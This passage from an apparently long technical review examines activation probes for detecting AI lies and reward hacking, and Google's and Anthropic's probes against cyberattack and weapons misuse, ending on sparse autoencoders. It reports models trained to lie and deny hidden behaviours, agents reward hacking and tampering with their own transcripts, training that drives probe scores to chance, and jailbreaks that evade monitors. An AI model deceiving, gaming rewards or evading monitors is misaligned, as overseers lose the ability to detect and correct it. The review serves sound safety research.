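The training pairs differ only in the instruction, so the probe may have learned to recognise a model that has been told to be dishonest rather than one that is lying. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found good evidence for this in a similar probe. Kumar asked Google's Gemma 3 models factual questions, told them either to answer honestly or to give false answers, and trained probes to separate the two sets. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

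However, the model had answered correctly in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples. A lie detector should score those answers as honest. The probe on the 27-billion-parameter model instead separated them from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, against 1.000 for the real lies, so it did not distinguish lying from answering correctly under a deceptive prompt. Kumar notes that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but thinks it more likely that the probe responds to the kind of prompt. A developer could still use it to find models operating under deceptive instructions, but it might miss a model that lies without being instructed to.

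Von Klinski and colleagues used a different method to separate the effect of truth from that of the prompt. They had three open models adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. In these roles, the models contradicted facts that they state correctly as ordinary assistants. Apollo's main probe distinguished these false answers from the ordinary assistant's true answers with an AUROC of 0.86 on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe could do this just by detecting the persona prompt, so the team placed both the true and the false answers after the same persona prompt. The AUROC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

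Another of their tests suggests that the probe may have been tracking whether an answer followed instructions. The model receives a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, contrary to the instruction, while the wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets. Apollo's main probe had an AUROC of 0.17 on such pairs, so it usually rated the wrong answer in square brackets as more honest. The table gives AUROCs for all three Apollo probes tested and for a new probe that the team designed to avoid this fault.

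| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Apollo, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| von Klinski and colleagues, facts and forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Apollo's team made the third probe from the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" in answer to a single question, then reversed its direction because it worked better that way. The direction therefore probably doesn't represent what the probe's name suggests.

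The team trained the new probe on simple true and false statements, and on cases where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly. In those cases the obedient answer is false, so the probe can't substitute obedience for truth. Its score in the last column is perfect, as expected, because the team built the training data to produce that result. The persona results are more impressive, because the probe scored at least 0.90 on all three models even though its training data contained no personas. The team expects that other shortcuts remain. A different group's probe scored almost perfectly on all their tests for known shortcuts on Gemma 4, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

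Writing style is another possible shortcut. When Kumar told the models to answer like a pirate, a poet or a robot, the probe on the largest model fell to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.485 over eight styles. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, got 0.983 on the other four, and concluded that narrow training data had caused the weakness. But the improved probe also read a different layer, and at that layer a probe without the extra training already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the recovery therefore came from the change of layer. This adds to the difficulty of choosing a layer before knowing what inputs the probe will receive.

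### Newer models and other kinds of lie

Apollo's result came from a single model that is now old. To test whether the method works on others, Cooney and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions it could answer correctly, adding prompts that pushed it to lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Chance performance is 0.5.

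The Apollo probe's median score was 0.84, which would mean catching about 69% of lies if its false positive rate stayed at 1%. Scores ranged from 0.64 on a small Qwen model to 0.95 on several larger ones, and the probe tended to work better on more capable models. This was welcome, because some earlier evidence had suggested that such probes would get worse as models improved.

The Apollo probe did much worse on models trained to lie. The team made 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denies. One version treats its user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms of the verb and adjective, but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says it has no information. On models like these, the probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. At a 1% false positive rate, a balanced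 accuracy of 0.52 would mean catching about 5% of lies.

Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers. Part of the problem was that the team had set the cut-off using ordinary chat. A developer could in principle choose a better one, but only with labelled examples of the lie in question, which would require having already found the lie.

The Apollo probe was still at chance when the team produced the gender behaviour with a system prompt instead of training, so training the lie into the model was probably not why it failed. It seems to have failed because denying knowledge about a user is a different kind of lie from giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. Another probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version but only 0.65 on the trained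 models, so training does seem to have made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

A language model that read the transcripts, including the written reasoning, scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82. It had an advantage because the team had discarded any run whose reasoning did not reveal the hidden belief. The monitor depends heavily on such reasoning. On trivia lies, it scored 0.98 for Kimi K2.6, which reasons at length before answering, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't. The Apollo probe scored 0.84 on Llama. This supports reading activations, though mainly for models that leave little written reasoning.

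Tests on Claude gave broadly similar results to the tests on trained lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in five settings at Anthropic. In two of them, the released version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 lied, for example by giving wrong answers to users who said they meant harm. In the other three, the team had trained a Claude model to deceive. One of these models followed secret instructions written in a simple cipher and denied knowing about them. The detectors could learn from unrelated data but not from labelled examples of the lies under test, which is a fair approximation of a developer's position. Asking the model whether its statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and truth probes did worse. The best method, which asked a version of the model given extra honesty training, reached 0.88.

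Replacing a linear probe with a larger classifier probably won't be enough by itself to detect new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings and used them to train Gemma 3 models further to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without any extra training. The detectors mostly generalised to lies that resembled the training lies on the surface. A detector trained on models that falsely denied one ability could recognise a model that played chess badly on purpose, but a detector trained on factual lies did not recognise lies told in role-play.

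Probes sometimes work on lies that researchers did not create for the test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested Qwen3 models that give untruthful answers on censored subjects, and found that probes detected these answers effectively and took little compute. It also reports that asking the model to classify its own answer worked well. These models don't seem to hide the truth very well, so they may be an easy case.

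Some researchers have looked for deception without training a probe, using the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, called features. A language model usually writes the features' labels, and some of those labels mention deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such features are active when a model lies. The researchers put 38 models into the decisive round of a party game, where the model secretly leads one of the two teams and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" or "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one about secrecy responded reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, but turning more than 100 deception-related features up or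 down did not stop it from lying.

The samples were small, with as few as two games for some models, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. But the findings have a plausible explanation. A feature's label describes the text on which the feature is active, and text can be about deception without its writer deceiving anyone, as in a novel about a con man.

### When a false statement is a lie

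Some of these failures may be due to incorrect labels. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the widely used test set Liars' Bench labels a reply a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rule excludes errors caused by ignorance, but it assumes that the model still believes the right answer after the prompt changes and intends the listener to believe the wrong one.

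In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers often can't support either assumption. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-wrote Apollo's paper. They are concerned with strategic deception, where a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. This is the kind of deception that would let a dangerous model pass its safety tests.

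The first difficulty in testing deception detectors is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without planning anything, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is choosing an action for its effect on someone else's beliefs. Researchers can try to distinguish reflex from strategy by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour adapts, for example whether the dog tries something else once its owner stops falling for the whining. A reflex is often the simpler explanation for a language model's behaviour, as with a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. A detector of strategic deception would be right to ignore that reflex, but would get a bad score for doing so.

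Role-play is another reason the labels are uncertain. In one scenario from MASK, a popular honesty test, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether there has been a breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, in a reply full of stage directions about its rigid posture and racing pulse. MASK would label that a lie, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher. The same doubt applies to Apollo's insider trading test, where the model is told to be a trading bot and may not think there is any boss to mislead.

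A prompt can also change what the model believes. After the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, a single sentence telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK scenarios. If Gemini believes that it is Qwen, then saying so is a mistake, not a lie, and we should not expect an activation pattern for lying.

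Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says by default as a helpful assistant, even if it fits the persona the model has taken on. They reason that a user who hears a falsehood is misled either way. This makes the labels clear, but it also makes a probe that follows the persona's beliefs wrong by definition. Someone who thinks the model has really taken on those beliefs would say that the probe was working. The same two interpretations apply to Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, in which a factuality probe's readings flipped as the model changed roles.

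Apart from these questions of principle, many labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a language model without the usual safety restrictions to check the answer key for a part of Liars' Bench in which models face dangerous technical questions from users who say they intend harm. The checking model disagreed with 34% of the labels on Llama's supposed lies and 13% of those on its honest answers. If those objections are right, a perfect lie detector would appear to have a recall of about 66% on this test. Hopkins and colleagues had a judge model recheck their labels with all the background information, and about a quarter changed. In one category, where a model judges an opinion differently if told that the opinion is its own, 46% changed.

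Models trained to lie only partly solve the problem. Their makers know what they were trained to hide, but a model trained to deny a fact may have learned to deny it automatically, or may have come to believe the denial. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For their own models, they required the belief to appear in the written reasoning and checked that some of the models acted on it in unfamiliar situations. The newer of the two gender models did so 78% of the time.

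Testing a lie detector is circular, and nobody has found a way around this. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to establish what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test a detector only on lies that some other method has already exposed. The lies that matter most for safety are those that no other method exposes, and a detector's recall on exposed lies is not an estimate of its recall on these.

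Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one helpful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not have a certain goal. A tool that responds to misbehaviour in general could fulfil the weak hope, even if it has no special connection with lying. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach with current methods. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, the best result from any of their non-text detectors was a balanced accuracy of 0.91, on the easier, prompted lies.

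### A probe for reward hacking

Reward hacking is a form of cheating in which an agent scores well on a task by exploiting the way it is scored, for instance by finding the hidden tests and writing code that satisfies only them. Researchers can usually inspect the files the agent opened and the code it wrote, so they can often label a case as cheating or not without first determining what the model believed.

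Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) presents probes for reward hacking. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in whether such tools are reliable. The company examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the test.

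Those startling rates depend on a broad definition of hacking. Goodfire's examples include recognising that a task is an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution word for word from memory when told to solve the problem. A reviewer can check a copied solution against the original, but reasoning about hidden tests is more ambiguous, because a conscientious programmer also thinks about what the tests will cover. When the label depends on the agent's thoughts rather than its actions, it raises some of the same problems as labelling statements as lies.

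Monitoring is easier when hacking is common. If at least half of all runs are hacks, most alarms from even a mediocre probe are correct. A developer training a model on tasks like these can also collect the about 300 independent examples needed to bound the probe's miss rate at 1%, which nobody can do for strategic deception.

Goodfire found its direction by taking the difference in means on simple, artificial code examples, but reports that the probes work well beyond that data. It also reports that they catch hacks that a language model reading the agent's written reasoning misses. A developer choosing between the two monitors needs to know how many more hacks the probe catches at the same false positive rate, because any monitor can catch cases that another misses if it raises more alarms. Confirming that the extra cases were hacks also requires evidence other than the written reasoning,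 such as the agent's edits to the test files.

A monitor that doesn't depend on an agent's text is useful because the agent may tamper with its transcript. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to learn how an evaluation was scored, and Goodfire points out that some of them tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Editing a transcript can mislead anyone who reads it, but it doesn't change a probe reading taken while the agent was working.

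Probes also take little compute. A probe works on activations that the model has already computed, and needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in them. For Gemma 3 27B, whose activations contain 5,376 numbers, that is about 11,000 operations per token. A second model of the same size, used as a judge, needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 54 billion per token. The difference would be smaller in a real system, because a developer can use a smaller judge or have it read only selected transcripts. Even so, a developer could run a probe on every token of a training run, which would be difficult with a large judge. Goodfire calls judging outputs with a second language model slow and prohibitively expensive at this scale.

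Its suggested uses include pausing a run while a hack is in progress, and finding broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating, so that developers can repair them. The second use is well suited to an imperfect probe, since a false alarm only means that someone checks a task that turns out to be fine. Using the probe to penalise the model during training would be riskier. Kumar cites Gupta and Jenner (2025), who trained models to keep producing deceptive outputs while lowering their scores on a probe, and the scores fell to chance. A developer who rewarded low scores on a cheating probe could end up with a model that still cheats but no longer triggers the probe.

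### Whether models know that they are cheating

Goodfire puts "know" in quotation marks in its text, but not in its title. It claims that reward hacking comes with an internal signal tied to concepts such as cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection. To check what the signal means, the company looked for the internet text that produced it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that cheated at its task by hiding information in a nearly invisible pattern.

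This suggests that the direction represents, at least in part, the general idea of doing well on a measure while missing its point. Because the direction came from artificial code, it might have represented only a quirk of that code, such as a fixed value where a calculation should be. A direction that represented only such a quirk would not pick out a passage about computer manufacturers.

But the signal was strong because the text was about a manufacturer's cheating, not because the model was cheating. A deception feature can be active on a novel about a con man for the same reason. During a coding task, the same signal could mean that the model recognises its own action as cheating. It could also mean that the tests are badly written and easy to exploit, that the instructions warn against exploiting them, or that the model has considered a shortcut and decided against it. The idea of cheating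 is present in all of these cases, but people would say that the model knows it is cheating only in the first.

Results from other probes make the simpler reading hard to dismiss. Kumar's deception probe tracked the prompt, so it gave the same scores whether or not the model had lied. DeLeeuw and colleagues compared a model's activations on prompts that led it to make an insider trade with those on prompts where it refused. The features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns", which describe trading rather than guilt. Reward hacking is confounded with failure, because models often cheat on tasks they can't solve. Sofroniew and colleagues found that activity along Claude's "desperate" direction rose as the model kept failing tests, so a probe trained on hacks could learn to detect repeated failure.

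Researchers could test these explanations by choosing a task on which the model cheats about half the time and comparing the runs in which it cheated with those in which it didn't. The instructions and tests would be the same in every run. If the probe responds to cheating rather than to the task, it should score the two groups differently, ideally from the moment the agent chooses the shortcut. Researchers could also give the agent explicit permission to use the answer key. The agent would then take the same action without breaking any rule, so a signal that represents cheating should weaken.

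Even if a probe cleanly separated cheating from honest work, that would show only that the model represents the two differently, which is much less than people usually mean by "know". Testing whether the representation affects what the model does would take a steering experiment.

The distinction hardly matters to someone looking for broken training tasks, because a task that makes a model represent cheating is worth inspecting whether or not the model cheats. It matters much more to a developer who wants to treat a low probe reading as evidence that a model is not cheating. A model might copy a solution from memory without representing this as cheating. Goodfire would count that as a hack, and a probe for the idea of cheating could miss it every time.

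## Misuse probes in Google's Gemini

Google already uses activation probes in Gemini, its main family of language models, to detect requests from the public for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse by users rather than misconduct by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which Google DeepMind did on Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model is now old, but the study is useful because it reports in detail where the probes failed.

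Google trains Gemini to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get around that training. Using a second language model as capable as Gemini to check every request might double the running cost, while a probe would add very little.

### Recognising a request for a cyberattack

The probe scores how likely the user's input is to be a request for help with a cyberattack. These requests are hard to identify because legitimate cybersecurity requests look so similar. A student who asks how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same words as someone planning a break-in, and defenders and attackers both ask for help finding flaws in code.

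Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts and a set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, called hard negatives. The training set was small, with 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. The team also lists hard negatives as training data but doesn't count them separately.

The team deliberately made the test prompts different from the training prompts. Ordinary requests came from one Google product in the training set and from another in the test set. The team also built prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens by surrounding a short request with large amounts of computer code. It left these out of the standard training data because of the cost.

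The team set the probe's cut-off by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. These weights reflect a product in which nearly all requests are harmless and users will not tolerate frequent blocking.

### Why a long prompt hides a short request

A probe can score every token, but the developer needs one decision for the whole prompt. Combining the token scores into one number is called pooling, and the simplest method is to average them.

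Suppose that each token in a 50-token harmful passage scores 4 and each ordinary token scores −1, except that one ordinary token in a million scores 4 by accident. The probe flags any prompt that scores above zero. The table compares two ways to score a prompt, averaging its token scores and taking the highest one.

| Tokens in the prompt | Average with the harmful passage | Average without it | Maximum with the harmful passage | Harmless prompts flagged by the maximum |
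|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | −1 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −0.975 | −1 | 4 | 1% |
| 900,000 | −0.9997 | −1 | 4 | 59% |

In the longest prompt, the harmful passage changes the average by about 0.0003. Lowering the cut-off would not help, because the averages for two harmless collections of code would differ by much more than that. The maximum stays at 4 however much text surrounds the passage, but a longer prompt has more chances to contain an accidental high score.

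The real probes failed in much the same way. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

### MultiMax and rolling windows

An attention probe pools more flexibly. It passes each activation through a small neural network and learns to give each token a score and a weight, so suspicious tokens can count for more. But the weights must still add up to a fixed total. If each harmful token in the example had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful passage would have 99.9% of the weight in the 100-token prompt but only about 5% in the 900,000-token prompt. The long prompt's pooled score would be about −0.74, still below the cut-off.

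The team's attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. These results contradict the paper's claim that the probe's weakness on long prompts comes from false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to avoid this dilution. It has several parts called heads, each with its own learned vector. Each head finds the token with the highest score along its vector, and the probe adds up these maxima:

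score = max over tokens of (v₁·y) + max over tokens of (v₂·y) + …

Here y is a token's activation after the small network transforms it, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the heads' vectors. Extra harmless text can raise the maxima but can't lower them. MultiMax missed 0.4% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. A version with 20 heads missed none of the attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

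The team compromised by averaging scores over short windows and taking the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, a single accidental score of 4 among scores of −1 gives an average of −0.5, which raises no alarm. The 50-token harmful passage fills whole windows, so its highest average is still 4. The actual probe weights the tokens in each window by attention, so a stray token can cause a false alarm only if it has both a high score and a large weight. This rolling-window probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, and the team used it for most of its further experiments.

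### Which shifts stayed hard

The table gives error rates for the main probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same requests. The first two columns of figures show false alarms, and the others show missed attacks. "Reworded" attacks are requests that another model disguised.

| Classifier | Ordinary short | Ordinary long | Short attacks | Long attacks | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Reworded |
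|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
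| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Better pooling largely solved the problem of length, but the rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns and over 40% of reworded attacks. Flash missed about half as many of each. The probe did better on hard negatives: it wrongly flagged 7% of the short ones, while Flash wrongly flagged 14%.

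More varied training data also helped. When the team added long prompts to the attention probe's training, its miss rate on long attacks fell from 88% to 1.3%, and it missed somewhat fewer multi-turn and reworded attacks. But the training cost rose 22-fold, because the activations for such long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones. The 41 training examples of multi-turn conversations were evidently too few.

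The team's overall test error, a weighted average, hides much of this. The error was only slightly lower for the rolling-window probe (2.6%), which works on long attacks, than for the attention probe (3.5%), which misses most of them. A developer who looked only at the average could deploy the wrong probe.

Tests on data like the training data can be just as misleading. On 12 public datasets without a deliberate shift, the ordinary attention probe was among the best. For each type of probe, the team trained 100 versions from different random seeds (the arbitrary starting values for training) and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This usually helped only slightly. Some rejected versions would have done much better on the test data, but nothing in the validation data identified them. The team recommends trying different architectures before spending much effort on seeds.

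Later studies suggest that probes on other models have the same difficulty. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes for high-stakes conversations that scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data and lost 0.20 to 0.28 on a new dataset. Its attention probe scored 0.755 there, whereas an earlier group reached about 0.96 with a 70-billion-parameter model, so model size may matter. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports more encouraging results for probes that detect when an AI agent has read malicious instructions hidden in outside material. Larger training sets narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new data, and probes trained in one language worked well in another.

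### Attackers who try again

Distribution shifts caused by an attacker differ from the others because the attacker can respond to the defence. To test known jailbreaks, the team used published methods to disguise its short attacks. The rolling-window probe missed 2.4% of these disguised attacks, fewer than Flash did. It performed much worse on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had individually reworded to disguise the request.

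*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post about its own misuse probes, describes a model's internal representations as much harder to manipulate than its final output. The Gemini results support this for published jailbreaks but not for reworded requests, of which the probe missed twice as many as a classifier that read only the text.

A miss rate per attempt also understates the danger from a persistent attacker. In one experiment, the DeepMind team found that repeating a first attempt worked better than letting the attacking model learn from its failures. After some optimisation, a single attempt evaded the monitor and obtained a harmful answer 26% of the time. If every attempt had that chance independently, ten attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others. Even so, a provider needs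 to act on repeated suspicious requests from one account as well as on single prompts. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

False alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are short attacks. At the error rates in the table, the rolling-window probe would catch about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

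A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and a language model for uncertain ones. It accepts prompts whose probe score is below a lower cut-off, treats those above an upper cut-off as attacks, and sends the rest to the language model.

To find good cut-offs, the team starts with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe from the two ends of the score range, where the probe is most confident, always choosing the step that adds the least error for each language model call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than the language model alone while calling it less often.

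Flash alone had a test error of 2.04%, and the best cascade of the rolling-window probe and Flash had a lower error at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the prompts it passes to Flash. These are about 8% of all prompts according to the paper's main text and about 3% according to an appendix. Either share would cost more than one-fiftieth of Flash's total if the prompts were of average length, so they were presumably shorter. The accuracy gain is less certain than the saving because the error bars overlap for most of the settings compared. The probe also worked better with Flash than with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

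Anthropic uses a similar design to protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that monitors every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including Claude's reply as it is written. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier made from a smaller Claude model, and the final score gives the probe and the classifier nearly equal weight. Because flagging an exchange only triggers this second check, the probe can flag many more exchanges than a system that refuses immediately.

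The company ran the system on real traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. This cost about a fortieth as much as running one large classifier on everything. Since almost all traffic is harmless, 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate. If 100 of every million requests were attacks and the system caught them all, 20% of its 500 refusals would be correct. That is far better than 1.3%, but the other 400 refusals would still be wrong.

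Anthropic's team also found that isolated high scores cause false alarms, and it averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. Unlike DeepMind's probe, which reads one layer in the middle of the model, Anthropic's combines activations from all layers. Using fewer layers let more attacks through. DeepMind's team did not compare its probe with this approach, which it lists as a limitation.

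Two text classifiers from Anthropic tended to rank jailbreak attempts similarly, while the probe's rankings agreed less with either of theirs. Adding the probe to a text classifier therefore caught more attacks than adding a second text classifier. This is direct evidence that a probe and a monitor that reads text can make different errors, at least when what they are meant to detect is in the conversation.

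Paid testers then made about 198,000 attempts to break the complete system. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that works on all the test questions (a universal jailbreak). Cunningham and colleagues calculate a rate of 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older system. But finding only one weakness is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 0.024 per thousand, so the count alone does not establish that the new system is more robust. The absence of a universal jailbreak is still encouraging.

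### An automated search for better probes

DeepMind's team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. One early success independently reproduced the team's own MultiMax idea, with a learned weight for each head. The final design takes both the highest and the lowest value in each head. Its overall test error was 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for the attention probe, and its difference from the rolling-window probe was not statistically significant.

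The probes trained only on short prompts, but the search's score included some long ones, so the search was partly guided by the problem that the final tests measured. Part of the apparent progress also came from lucky random seeds. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve its attack prompts, the scoring rule counted a missing response as a success, so the search produced prompts long enough to crash the servers. The team then changed the rule. It recommends running small searches first and tracking measures that the search does not optimize.

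### Probes in later models

Google still uses probes but publishes little about them. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards that run while people use the model, along with language-model classifiers and monitors of the model's written reasoning. Kramár and colleagues thank a Google group called Gemini Introspection for putting probes into production, so the introspection probes probably come from the same work. Mowshowitz complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes internal components that catch dangerous inputs that look innocent. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that the next model builds on Argon's safeguards, including its real-time defences against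 misuse.

Anthropic has extended its probes from weapons to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was using them to flag possible cyber misuse while Claude writes its replies, and might block traffic it identified as malicious. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic developed six such probes for the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

These deployments show that companies consider probes useful enough to include in their products, but not how often the current probes fail. Kramár and colleagues call Google's deployment successful and say their findings informed it. However, the error rates they report come from test sets, not live traffic, and they don't state which design Google adopted.

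### What made misuse a suitable target

A user who wants help with an attack has to convey the request to the model, even if in disguise, so an expert can usually label the prompt by reading it. For reworded requests, the DeepMind team also examined Gemini's answer. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer was at least as harmful as the one a version without safety training gave to the original request. The team acknowledges that some labels are probably still wrong, but people can inspect and correct them.

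A hidden intention may not appear in the prompt or the answer, so an expert who reads both may be unable to label it. Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda worked on the Gemini probes and also argued, in their paper with Smith, that researchers often can't establish whether a model is deceiving anyone. Their conclusions differ because different labels are available for the two tasks.

Developers can also correct many mistakes in misuse detection. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets security professionals apply for reduced blocking if the filters interrupt their work, and decisions usually come within seven business days. Missed attacks are harder to find than false alarms, but a provider can look for them in an account's later activity or learn of them from victims, then add them to the training data. If a model successfully hides its intentions, however, the developer may never get an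 example to train on.

The pooling methods would still help detect hidden intentions, since an AI agent may misbehave only briefly during a very long task. A cascade would be much less useful. It works for misuse because the language model that receives the uncertain cases can read the request and judge it, but a hidden intention may leave no trace in the text.

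## Sparse autoencoders and the return to single neurons

The probes described so far need labelled examples. Google's experts could label requests for cyberattacks because they knew what they were looking for, but a developer worried that a model has picked up an unexpected goal has no examples to label. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, would work in such cases. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without any labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction means.

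A safety decision could rest on such a dictionary only if it contained the important concepts, came out much the same each time someone trained it, and had correct labels. To be worth training, it should also detect things that a plain probe misses. Researchers have tested SAEs on all of these points, with mostly poor results. In late 2026 several groups argued that single neurons, which SAEs were supposed to replace, had been readable all along.

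### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small separate network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

Here W₁ is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, b₁ is a list of constants, and σ is a function that sets low scores to zero. Each row works like a tiny linear probe, so z contains one score per feature, and nearly all the scores are zero. This list is the sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

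x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Apart from the constant b₂, the rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts both halves to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many features. The number of active features is hard to optimise directly, so some designs use a smoother penalty and others fix that number in advance.

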